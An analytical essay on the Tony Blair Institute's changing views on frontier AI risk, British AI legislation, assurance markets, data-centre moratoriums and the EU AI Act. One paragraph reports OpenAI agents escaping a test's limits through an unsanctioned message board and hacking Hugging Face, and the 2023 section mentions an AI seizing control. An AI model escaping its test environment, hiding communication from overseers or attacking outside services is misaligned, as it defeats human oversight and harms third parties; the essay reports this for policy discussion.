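# The Tony Blair Institute on frontier AI: risk, regulation and international governance

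## What the institute says about the dangers of AI and about slowing it down

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI) is a not-for-profit organisation that advises political leaders on strategy, policy and delivery. Tony Blair, prime minister of the United Kingdom from 1997 to 2007, set it up in 2016 and is its executive chairman. *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*, a profile by the Asian Development Bank, says technology is part of all three kinds of advice. The institute has worked with more than 40 leaders, according to its press release *Low- and middle- income countries should treat AI as public infrastructure* (2026). Its policy staff write most of its AI papers, and Jakob Mökander directs the science and technology team. Outsiders are often co-authors. William Hague, a former leader of the Conservative Party, shared the byline with Blair on a 2023 report, and the AI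 company Faculty co-wrote another in 2024. Blair also gives his own views, usually more bluntly than his staff do.

The institute is funded by donations and by fees from governments. Its biggest known donor is the foundation of Larry Ellison, who co-founded the software company Oracle. Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale, two investigative newsrooms, reported in September 2025 that Ellison had given or pledged at least £257 million since 2021. Citing former staff, they alleged that the money had made the institute an advocate for technology in general and sometimes for Oracle in particular. The institute denies this and says donors do not decide its policy. The dispute resumed in February 2026, when the Treasury took on the institute and several large technology companies to advise on AI in public services. Campaigners likened this to "inviting in foxes to consult on the future of the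 henhouse", according to The Guardian's *Treasury Enlists Blair Think Tank to Advise on AI Integration* (2026).

Oracle sells cloud computing, so the institute is also promoting its main donor's market when it urges governments to adopt AI quickly and allow new data centres. This commercial interest is a fair reason to read its papers with some suspicion, but it does not explain everything in them. Ellison had been funding the institute for about two years when it published its gravest account of AI, which warned of technology companies growing more powerful than states.

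Much of the dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. Britain has no statute for such models. It relies on sector regulators, so the medicines regulator deals with AI in medicines and the financial regulator with AI in finance. *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a joint paper from the Tony Blair Institute and others in September 2024, praised this approach as adaptable and grounded in context. It also found that many regulators lack resources, powers and technical expertise, and that a model with such a wide range of uses may need someone to assess it as a whole.

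AISI is the British body that evaluates whole models. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised that it would examine and test new types of AI and share its conclusions with other countries and companies (NDTV, 2023). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) compares the work to crash-testing a car. This comparison slightly overstates AISI's role, because it has no legal power to block a model's release.

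### How the account of the danger changed

The institute gave its starkest warning in June 2023, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT. In *A New National Purpose*, the report that Blair and Hague signed, Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023) called the risks of AI "profound". They wrote that machines able to outperform humans would have capabilities that nobody could yet imagine. They thought the future was hard to predict because progress in AI comes mostly from tinkering and very little from theory, so the people who make a model do not know everything it can do. The computing power used for training was also doubling roughly every six months. At that pace, models a decade later would be trained with a million times more computing power, though they doubted that the pace would fully hold.

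The institute sorted the dangers of AI into six kinds. Four are biased or malfunctioning systems, invasions of privacy, disinformation, and economic harms such as unemployment and the concentration of market power. The fifth is security, which includes criminals using AI to design nerve agents. The sixth is the existential danger that an inadequately aligned AI system smarter than humans might carry out a "seizure of ultimate control" in pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. The institute gave this danger one sentence and no probability, adding only that the six kinds differ in likelihood and scale.

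They gave more space to why governments could not leave the matter to companies. They argued that competition makes safety less of a priority, that a company in control of advanced AI could become more powerful than the state, and that officials cannot regulate what they cannot understand or predict. Their proposals were oddly in tension, because they wanted ministers to dissolve the existing AI Council and take more advice from leading technology companies, but also wanted strong public research so that the state would have advice free of conflicts of interest. They proposed a national safety laboratory, Sentinel, to provide some of that independent advice.

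By October 2023 the emphasis had begun to shift. The Tony Blair Institute's *As the UK's AI Safety Summit Approaches* (2023) told leaders that countries which adapt quickly will thrive and the rest will fall behind. The same commentary, which the Jamaica Observer ran as *Gov'ts must take steps to harness AI* (2023), also insisted that there could be "no trade-off between AI safety and progress". Seven months later, in their foreword *Governing in the age of AI*, Blair and Warner, Faculty's chief executive, described investing in AI as "for the most part" "low-risk, high-reward". They were referring to businesses and public services buying and using AI, and that view is compatible with fearing what a future model might do. But they were now most concerned about the risk of failing to act.

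The joint paper of September 2024 took a calmer tone on frontier AI than the 2023 report. It rated the cyber, biological and national-security risks of the models then available as limited. It called the public-safety risks "emerging" and said a more centralised and proactive approach might become necessary as capabilities advanced.

On cyber, the 2024 judgement of "limited at present" held for about a year and a half. Britain usually takes longer than that to pass a law. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its ability to hack. According to the Carnegie Endowment, AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to the Mythos models, so that it could look for vulnerabilities before they reached critical infrastructure. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence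 in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This doesn't prove that the 2024 judgement was wrong about the models of the time, and it has no bearing on what the 2024 paper said about biology.

In its February 2026 press release, the institute went further and argued that the debate had to move beyond principles and frontier risks. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026), a commentary published on 15 July, discusses worries about jobs, the energy that data centres use, online safety, and the growing concentration of AI in a few firms. "Techlash" is the institute's word for public and political hostility to AI. The commentary mentions national security in a list but does not mention loss of human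 control. The closest it comes is a reference to unspecified "legitimate risks" that might accompany increasingly capable systems.

Two longer papers followed in September. The institute's index of publications, *Shaping policy & debate*, presents one as a case for a stronger centre of government that drives technological change. The other is about AI assurance, the testing, auditing and certifying of AI systems, which the institute calls vital for safe deployment and good for trust and growth. Its title mentions safety again, but as something that makes "confident adoption" possible, whereas in 2023 the institute thought that controlling advanced AI might remain an unsolved research problem.

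Lawfare describes the same shift among the G7 governments, whose leaders dropped earlier mentions of deepfake fraud and AI-powered biological threats from a statement on prosperity, and at the international summits, which focused on safety in Britain in 2023 and on economic opportunity by Paris in 2025. Because the institute makes its living by advising governments, it would feel pressure to follow them with or without Oracle. The July commentary does not mention the possibility of an AI system seizing control, but it neither retracts the 2023 warning nor argues that this could never happen.

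### The case against moratoriums

The institute wrote the July commentary amid unfavourable polling on AI, much of it its own. In the UK, 45 per cent of adults see AI as a risk to society and 16 per cent see it as an opportunity. An earlier survey with the pollster Ipsos, published in the institute's *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk* (2025), asked about the economy and found that 39 per cent saw AI as a risk and 20 per cent as an opportunity. More than 3,700 adults took part, according to Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*. Of those who had never used AI, 56 per cent saw it as a risk, compared with 26 per cent of weekly users. Using AI may make people less worried about it, but people who distrust a technology also tend to avoid it, and a single survey is not enough to separate the two effects.

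The institute's explanation is that AI has become a focal point for older anxieties about the cost of living, failing services and governments that cannot cope. That is surely partly right, but it fits badly with one of the institute's own figures. MLex's *Twice as many in UK see AI as economic risk* (2025) reports that 59 per cent of respondents to the same Ipsos survey saw AI as a risk to national security, far more than saw it as a risk to the economy. The July commentary has a detailed answer for people who worry about work or electricity bills, but almost nothing for those who worry about national security.

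The institute objects to blunt restrictions, above all moratoriums on data centres. Worries about energy around Dublin led to an attempt to pause new grid connections for several years. American legislators have proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres, and more and more local authorities are passing their own restrictions.

"Individual countries cannot stop this transition," the institute writes. It argues that frontier development will continue regardless of national choices, so a country that blocks data centres gives up investment without making the world any safer. The loss goes beyond investment, because countries that missed earlier technological revolutions ended up with lasting gaps in productivity, industrial capacity and skilled people. Such gaps compound as capital and talent go where the industry already is. A moratorium also would not fix what people were angry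 about, since the grid would be just as weak and workers just as exposed when it ended.

The institute ends its argument by comparing AI to nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, public anxiety and reactive political decisions contributed to decades of stagnation in nuclear energy. The institute says this raised emissions, made energy systems less resilient and left many countries without cheap, clean power they could have had. It adds that AI "has not had an equivalent moment", but warns that governments turning to bans risk making the same mistake.

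The institute wants what it calls "yes, and" measures instead of bans. It says governments should test policies to help workers before unemployment rises, use the demand from data centres to pay for better grids and new nuclear technology, and intervene online only where the danger is clear, as with fraud or the protection of children. IPPR, a rival think tank, also expects a techlash but blames it on something else. Carsten Jung, an associate director there, complains that policy is all about speeding up adoption and not about where adoption is taking the country.

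The institute has a strong case against a British ban on data centres, because such a ban would barely affect frontier AI development. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has unintentionally supported this point. Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, reports him arguing that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence.

The argument does not transfer well to a pause in the training of more powerful models. Its opening premise, about a country acting alone, is nearly true of Britain but much less true of the United States, where, as Macon-Cooney and colleagues observed in 2023, technology giants do most of the frontier research. The US government could slow much of that research by itself. The premise also leaves open whether several states could slow down together. Arms-control treaties normally start from a situation in which each state would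 lose by stopping alone, and states have signed some of them. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, wants Britain to use its presidency of the G20 to secure guardrails against loss of control, and accepts that this needs both the United States and China. They may well refuse, but the institute would have to argue that they will, which it did not do in July.

The point about missed revolutions also has a gap. The losses it describes fall on countries that fail to use a technology, but a country can put today's models into every hospital and tax office while developers hold back the next generation. The institute itself separates using AI from developing it when it advises smaller states. Its February release describes low- and middle-income countries leading on adoption while the United States and China race at the frontier, and its *Reimagined State* collection includes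 a proposal for Britain to become a world leader "without trying to own the frontier". But in July the institute called leadership at the frontier necessary to protect national interests. It is hard to see how both positions can be right for a country of Britain's size.

The institute claims only that the backlash "contributed" to nuclear power's stagnation, which is sensible, since reactors also became very expensive to build. But in each of its three cases, the public turned against the technology after an accident. Somebody who wants AI to spread should therefore care a great deal about preventing the first serious accident, and might accept some delay at the frontier to do so. The comparison also assumes that the world will survive the accident and be able to learn from it, as it could from a regional catastrophe like Chernobyl. The sixth risk in the institute's own 2023 list might leave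 nobody able to learn.

### Pausing, pacing and Blair's answer

In September 2026 the dispute moved from data centres to the models themselves, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic and warned that developers were "gambling with our lives". Koopman (2026) reports in *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'* that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, then backed calls to "pace" development at the frontier. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI runs on, said that forecasts of human extinction by 2030 were "not grounded in science" and wanted developers to go as fast as they safely could.

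Huang and everyone else in that exchange who runs a company have money at stake. Slowing frontier development could benefit the companies already leading it. That month, Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, urged readers to take a warning from Anthropic seriously, but not to treat it as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Coxon is harder to dismiss on grounds of self-interest, having left.

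In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. In December, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with a modeled estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This estimate is the best evidence so far for the institute's premise, and it extends the premise from countries to companies, since one developer that slows down alone changes very little. It is equally good evidence for a collective agreement, because it shows how little to expect from companies that slow down voluntarily.

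The Elders, a group of former heads of government and other senior statesmen, had made a broader challenge on 27 March in *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed the declaration. The signatories reject the arguments that the technology moves too quickly to regulate, that companies will regulate themselves, and that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. "There is nothing inevitable about how AI develops," they write. They single out the premature use of commercial AI in weapons, surveillance and the erosion of rights, and the electricity and water that data centres consume.

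The signatories accept that AI is "here to stay" and ask governments to change its trajectory, not to stop it. They disagree with the institute about how much of that trajectory governments can choose. The institute thinks a government chooses how well to govern a transition that is coming anyway, while the Elders think governments acting together can change the transition itself.

Blair gave his own answer on 21 September, when the institute released its two new papers. He wrote that leaders should not ask whether AI is good or bad, because it is "simply the thing: the defining technological reality of our age". He argued that countries that failed to absorb earlier technological shifts had suffered "profound and compounding disadvantage", and that no government could protect itself from AI by ignoring it. *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (Harding, 2026)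 shows that he would extend this even to the work of the intelligence services. Walsh (2026), in *Shoehorning AI into politics is the worst idea imaginable*, had already quoted a version of Blair's line in May, and called the pressure on politicians to spread AI through public life "a self-generated hallucination".

Blair's answer works as a reply to somebody who wants to ignore AI, but Coxon, Amodei and the Elders are asking how fast a few companies should build systems more capable than the present ones. Agreeing with everything Blair wrote about adoption doesn't commit anyone to a view on that. His institute was more careful than he was that day. Koopman reports that in its papers the institute rejects both a free pass for AI companies and slamming on the brakes, and calls for a much larger system of independent testing. Such testing takes time, and somebody has to be able to hold back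 a model that fails until the developer has fixed it.

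## What the institute wants from British law

The institute first proposed British rules for frontier AI in the 2023 report that Blair and Hague signed. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted developers to notify the government of any training run above roughly the scale of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They also wanted stricter conditions for anyone seeking larger amounts of public compute, the computing power that the state buys and shares among researchers and companies.

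Neither rule would have stopped a company from building a model. The first would have given officials some early warning, which was useful if even developers did not know everything their models could do. The second would have been easy to enforce because the state controls public compute, but it would have applied mainly to academics and start-ups. It would have missed the large developers, which mattered most, because they own their hardware or rent it from cloud providers.

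### The joint paper of 2024

By September 2024 Keir Starmer's new Labour government was drafting a bill that would have covered only the safety of frontier AI. Press reports said that ministers planned to make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and to turn AISI into a body at arm's length from government. The Tony Blair Institute brought in outsiders to write a joint paper on what the bill should contain.

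Mökander and his colleague Marie Teo wrote it with four academics: Helen Margetts, Robert Trager and Keegan McBride of Oxford, and Nitarshan Rajkumar of Cambridge. Rajkumar had previously advised the secretary of state whose department was drafting the bill. Four of the nine contributors worked for AI companies: Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Owen Larter of Microsoft, Rebecca Stimson of Meta and Max Fenkell of Scale AI. The institute stated that co-authorship did not imply agreement with every point and that contributing did not imply endorsement.

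The disclaimers matter because two of the paper's positions are hard to reconcile. In one chapter the co-authors want binding duties on developers to manage and report risks. In another they argue that, because the United States has no similar rules, Britain should for now regulate how people use models rather than the models themselves. Mökander was clearer in the Tony Blair Institute's press release *Leading AI figures share recommendations ahead of 'AI Bill'* (2024), where he called the narrow bill "a good first step" and wanted the government to go further.

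Beyond a narrow bill, the institute mainly wanted more support for Britain's existing regulators. It would accept such a bill only alongside a timetable for other AI legislation and much more money for these regulators. The government had given them £10 million to prepare for AI, compared with £400 million for AISI up to the end of the decade. Some fields, such as educational software, had no regulator at all. The institute argued that harms like discrimination arise in particular uses of AI, and that a regulator who knows the field is best placed to spot them.

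Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found much the same weaknesses two years later. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes the law as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. More money would help with some of these problems, but it would not stop powerful developers from passing liability on to the businesses and public bodies that deploy their systems, which the committee also criticises. A regulator of lenders, for example, deals with the lender and may have no authority over the company that built the model. The institute nevertheless recommended sector-specific regulation again in January 2026, according to MLex's *Countries must shape regulation to develop distinct AI strengths, says think tank* (2026).

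The co-authors wanted the first duties on frontier AI to fall only on well-resourced developers. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies had promised to assess their models' risks, define which risks would be intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below that level, and set out what they would do if they could not. The co-authors thought these promises were a sensible starting point but doubted that all of them would translate easily into law. They advised leaving technical detail to officials and expert bodies, who can revise it without going back to Parliament.

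AISI would be independent by statute but have no power to punish anyone. It would develop ways of testing models, promote international standards, support outside assessors and report publicly on whether companies complied. The co-authors feared that companies would stop cooperating with AISI if it became a regulator. They also had reason to insist on statute, since an earlier government had promised its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation independence and never delivered it.

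Existing regulators would handle enforcement first, with clearer or wider responsibilities. Until Parliament had settled those responsibilities, ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence, with safeguards against political misuse. A new regulator for frontier AI might follow. The co-authors admitted that fines have little effect on such companies, and wanted the powers partly as a signal and partly to prepare for stronger rules. In the press release, the institute left out the possible new regulator and recommended funding the existing ones "rather than creating a new cross-cutting AI regulator".

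### The trouble with a fixed threshold

A law that covers only the most capable models needs a way to identify them. A common method is a compute threshold, which applies the law to any model trained with more than a set number of calculations. The co-authors thought it premature to write such a threshold into an act of Parliament.

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations for $60 million would face extra duties in Europe but none under two American rules, although its capabilities would be the same everywhere. It would use five times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but only half the 10²⁶ threshold that the United States set in a 2023 executive order. It would also fall outside SB 1047, a Californian bill that applied to models costing more than $100 million to train.

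Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. If training compute doubles every six months, as it was doing in 2023, it grows tenfold in roughly 20 months, so a threshold set at the frontier would by then cover models with a tenth of the frontier's compute. Cost thresholds have the opposite problem, because more capable models fall below them as training gets cheaper. A small model trained for a harmful purpose may fall below both kinds of threshold.

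The co-authors expected that regulators would need to combine several measures and keep updating them. Regulators would still face the hard choice of how to combine them. A rule covering any model above either 10²⁵ operations or $100 million would include the model in the example, while a rule requiring both would not. A fixed threshold is crude, but developers can tell in advance whether the law applies to them. The institute proposed something close to a fixed threshold in 2023, since outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

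The two American thresholds did not last. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, 17 days after the joint paper came out, partly because of a worry the co-authors shared, that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The co-authors had advised Britain to align with that order where it could, so their preference for leaving the numbers out of primary legislation was prudent. California did return to 10²⁶ in SB 53, a lighter law that Newsom signed in September 2025.

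### Who would make a developer submit to testing?

With AISI confined to science and a new regulator postponed, the institute looks mainly to AI assurance to check the models. In 2024 it said that companies were responsible for the safety of their own systems and might best ensure it by using a market of independent assessors. AISI would supply the standards, and the government could help start the market with advance commitments to buy.

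By July 2026 assurance had become a central part of how the Tony Blair Institute thinks states should govern AI. In its commentary on the techlash, the institute describes an assurance profession with accreditation bodies, certificates, auditors and a supply of trained people, and says that not every country needs a comprehensive AI law. It returned to assurance in its September paper.

A good argument for this approach is that specialist firms can pay for scarce experts more easily than a ministry can, and can change their methods without waiting for Parliament. A developer with a respected certificate should also win customers from one without, and the institute hopes this would create a "race to the top". Britain also has a head start. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the cluster of organisations around AISI with 12,500 jobs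 and more than £1 billion a year for the economy. They add that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), thought the industry could eventually be worth nearly £20 billion a year.

But if testing is left to the market, only what somebody will pay to have tested gets tested. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool wants to know whether it works, and can refuse to buy one without a certificate. Nobody who pays for a chatbot has the same reason to find out whether it would help a stranger make a nerve agent, because the buyer gets the benefit and other people bear the risk. That is the usual reason for a legal requirement. Financial auditing is the obvious example for AI assurance to follow, and the law requires large companies to hire an auditor.

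Some dangers also arise before a system has any customers. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident in a letter to the AI minister, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what rules required companies to report such events. Buyers could hardly have prevented the incident by insisting on certificates, because it happened during testing.

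The interim penalties in the 2024 paper offer a tentative answer, since ministers could fine a company that ignored its legal duties, and those duties could include testing. AISI would not be involved in enforcement, so the institute can support compulsory tests and still oppose turning AISI into a regulator. In July 2026 the institute mentioned regulatory oversight as one part of an assurance system but did not say who should have the power to make an unwilling developer take part.

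### What became of the bill

The co-authors had suggested introducing the bill in early 2025. Starmer's government never did, and neither has that of Andy Burnham, who succeeded him in 2026. The institute meanwhile turned to other parts of AI policy. In 2025 it advised Britain to concentrate on deploying AI rather than training its own frontier models. It also supported a copyright exception that would let developers train on published work unless the owner opted out.

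That second piece of advice is in tension with the government's later case against a bill. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told a Commons committee on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At Labour's conference that autumn he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports his argument that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to develop a frontier language model, and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop one there.

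John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was "overstating the position". Training on unlicensed work can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim from the owners, and a developer with licences may train any model it likes. Since Narayan is mostly wrong, the institute's opt-out would spare developers an expense rather than remove one of the two barriers he relies on. Copyright is in any case a poor substitute for a safety law, because it concerns who owns the training data and not what the finished model can do.

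On 18 November the committee that Narayan had written to, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report starts from a premise the institute shares, that Britain will not get the benefits of AI unless people trust it, but draws a firmer conclusion from it. It lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, and its remedies include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The institute was not on the panels at the inquiry's opening session on 13 October. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the MPs heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then four developers, then AISI and senior officials. The panel list does not show whether the institute sent written evidence.

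The committee and the 2024 paper agree most closely on incident reporting. The paper proposed that the narrow bill cover it, and the committee counts the lack of a mandatory scheme as a gap. Britain has no such scheme because there has been no bill.

The committee and the co-authors disagree more about access to models. The committee objects that AISI has no statutory right to see a model before release. The co-authors wanted to leave the terms of access to officials, and warned that if Britain asked for too much, other governments would ask for the same and put trade secrets at risk. Their approach relied on companies' goodwill, which turned out to depend on Washington. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. AISI had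 stayed out of regulation, as the co-authors advised, but this did not protect its access. A statutory right might not have protected it either, because developers would have had to choose between a legal duty in Britain and a request from the White House, and it is not clear which they would have followed.

The committee also wants the state to be able to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The co-authors accepted that the government needs some way to intervene when the risk is high enough, and mentioned delaying a release as one possibility. But they doubted that Britain alone could block a model worldwide.

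The co-authors thought open release, where a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, had had good effects so far, and they wanted strong evidence before any restriction. The committee gives more weight to the fact that nobody can recall a model after publication. Two years of progress explain part of this difference, and the co-authors had said that openness might become a problem as models improved. The institute has probably not moved all the way to the committee's view, since it has proposed a national open-source AI laboratory for Britain.

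### How much leverage Britain has

In 2024 the co-authors told ministers to be realistic, because most AI development happens abroad and a measure that only slows a model's release in Britain does little for safety. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, when he rejected compulsory independent testing. He argued that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to their technology if it passed a law alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). Constantin (2026) quotes him in the headline *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*.

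Domestic law can nevertheless reach foreign developers if it applies to what they sell in Britain. Britain's medicines regulator already decides whether a Swiss or American drug may be sold in the country, wherever it is made. A law that applies to training in Britain is easier to avoid, because developers can train elsewhere. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in the English courts, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. To avoid a law on sales, a developer would have to give up its British customers.

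Reynolds fears that developers would withhold their products from Britain. Google and Meta have both held back AI products from the European Union, a much bigger market, because of its rules. They later launched those products there, which suggests that delay is more likely than permanent withdrawal. Even a delay would be serious to the institute, which thinks the damage from slow adoption compounds, but the size of the risk depends on what the law demands. Reporting incidents and sharing test results would be a small burden for developers, and the information would be useful far beyond Britain. A power to halt deployment would burden them much more and protect only people in Britain, so the co-authors are right to be sceptical of it. Their scepticism is even more justified for open-weight models from China, which British users can download whatever ministers decide.

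Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so at least one frontier developer is within reach of British law. The 2024 paper suggested basing the first legal duties on promises that the largest companies had already made. If a company left Britain over a law requiring it to keep those promises, ministers would have good reason to doubt that it had ever intended to keep them.

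## What the institute says about the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the kind of law that Britain has put off. It sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk uses, which include software that screens job applicants and AI safety components in products, must meet requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes mostly need only a disclosure, and most other uses face no new duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, whatever people use them for. The Council and the Parliament added this chapter to the European Commission's 2021 draft, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). All developers of these models must document them. Developers of the largest, which the Act identifies mainly by the 10²⁵ threshold, must also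 assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply.

### From 2023 to 2024

In its 2023 report, published while the EU was still negotiating the Act, the institute called for British rules that would go further than existing proposals but be more attractive to companies than the EU's approach. These aims are compatible if the strict rules apply to very few companies. The institute's proposed duty to notify the government of the largest training runs would have affected only a handful of developers, whereas the EU was also drafting duties for employers, banks and manufacturers.

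By September 2024 the Act was in force, and the Tony Blair Institute and its academic co-authors favoured aligning Britain with it where possible. They argued that differences between countries' rules harm trade, and also harm safety if governments compete by lowering their standards. They suggested that British drafters build on the Act's definition of general-purpose AI, which covers models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

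The institute was most interested in the Act's code of practice, which the EU expected to finish by April 2025, and thought the planned British AI bill might influence the code. Britain never introduced the bill, and the EU published the code in July 2025.

### *Europe in the Age of AI*

The Tony Blair Institute's tone changed with *Europe in the Age of AI*, published on 17 November 2025. Blair signed the foreword with two other former prime ministers, Sanna Marin of Finland and Matteo Renzi of Italy, who both advise the institute. The three complain about complex regulation in general but do not mention the AI Act. In the body of the paper, the institute uses the Act as its main example of what is wrong with European digital regulation.

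The institute argues that companies and public bodies are struggling to develop and use AI under so many overlapping rules. It asks the EU to simplify reporting, apply the law consistently across member states, and centralise more of the enforcement. It also wants Europe to re-examine its commitment to the precautionary principle, which it describes as limiting new technologies to guard against hypothetical risks. It reports that postponing the Act is one of the changes people suggest most consistently, but it does not explicitly ask for a delay or propose a date.

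The institute's most developed idea is to rely less on one law for every use of AI and more on separate packages for health care, energy, manufacturing and finance. Each package would have clear rules, common standards and a fast track to approval. The institute points to aviation and medicines, where Europe combined open markets with a single rulebook and a trusted safety agency, and companies like Airbus and Novo Nordisk did well. It says that none of this "aims to deregulate". The proposal is close to the sector-specific regulation the institute has long supported in Britain, except that the rules would be European.

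Some of the institute's evidence against the Act is weak. It says that Europeans get the most advanced American models months late, which is often true, but the best-known delays had other causes. Google held back its Bard chatbot in 2023, and Meta held back its AI assistant in 2024, after Ireland's data-protection regulator raised concerns. Apple blamed EU competition rules when it delayed its AI features in 2024. All three delays came before the Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025.

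The institute also does not estimate what the Act costs. It cites an 8 per cent fall in profits among companies exposed to the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and reporting costs of at least €60 billion a year under two cybersecurity laws. It could hardly have given a comparable figure for the high-risk duties, because they had not started. The institute does not openly ask for the GDPR to change, despite citing the fall in profits. Markeviciute (2025), in *Reforms to boost AI in the EU*, a mostly favourable opinion piece, points out this omission and calls the subject politically dangerous in Europe.

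Regulation takes up only part of the paper. The institute's announcement of it, *Europe should become a tech power to secure its future prosperity* (2025), puts recommendations on computing power, adoption and energy first. The institute wants Europe, including Britain and other countries outside the EU, to hold at least 10 per cent of the world's computing capacity. By its figures the United States has 17 times as much capacity as Europe, so Europe's share can be no more than about 6 per cent. Europe would have to nearly double that share while other countries were also adding capacity.

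Those data centres would need cheaper electricity. Industrial users in the EU paid about €0.20 per kilowatt-hour in 2024, compared with less than €0.09 in the United States and China. The institute wants Europe to finish joining up its national energy markets and to build nuclear plants as a continental programme. Countries would buy standard reactors together and accept one another's safety approvals. The institute hopes this would bring savings like those in South Korea and China, where costs fell by up to 40 per cent.

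The institute complains that Europeans save a great deal but invest little of it in new companies. Households keep €11.5 trillion in cash and deposits, and pension funds put less than 0.5 per cent of their holdings into private equity or venture capital. The institute wants a single European capital market, a continental stock exchange and a "28th regime", meaning one set of company rules that a start-up could use across the EU instead of 27 national ones. The institute also wants to make it easier for companies to lay off staff, with Danish-style welfare protection for those who lose their jobs.

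### Which part of the Act does the institute object to?

In its November paper, the institute does not separate the duties on general-purpose models from those on high-risk uses, and it does not discuss the code of practice or the high-risk category. This is a serious omission, because the two sets of duties fall on different companies for different reasons. The high-risk rules may apply to a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool. The duties on the largest models fall on a few developers, most of them American, and exist because one dangerous model could do harm in any sector.

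Nearly all of the institute's complaints about the Act concern the first group. It says the Act has conflicted with other rules in health care, financial services, manufacturing and pharmaceuticals. It also accepts that Europe cannot compete at the frontier today, so few European companies would gain if the EU relaxed the duties on the largest models.

The institute could therefore hold both its 2024 and 2025 positions without contradiction. In discussing the Act, the 2024 paper focuses mainly on the rules for general-purpose models, while the 2025 paper is mainly about the burden on companies that use AI. But the institute has not given this explanation. If the EU took literally the institute's call for sector-specific rules over an "all-encompassing horizontal framework", nobody would be clearly responsible for a model that works in every sector, a problem the 2024 paper identified in Britain.

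### What the EU changed in 2026

The Council and the Parliament agreed on amendments on 7 May 2026. According to A&amp;O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or education, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, the start date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

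| What the institute raised in November 2025 | What the 2026 law does | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, as a common suggestion | Postpones the high-risk duties by 16 or 12 months | Yes |
| Simpler reporting | Shortens registration entries and lightens paperwork for smaller companies | Partly |
| More central enforcement | Gives the EU's AI Office sole charge of many systems that a model's own developer builds on it, with powers to inspect and fine | Partly |
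| Sector rules in place of general ones | Moves machinery to its own sector's rules and lets the Commission switch off duplicate duties for some other products | Partly |
| Fast-track approval in key sectors | Creates no general fast track | No |
| A rethink of the precautionary principle | Keeps the Act's risk-based structure and adds new bans | No |

The new bans cover AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act simplified?* (2026) explains that the bans apply from 2 December 2026 and that breaking them can cost a company €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The amendments left the main duties on general-purpose models in place.

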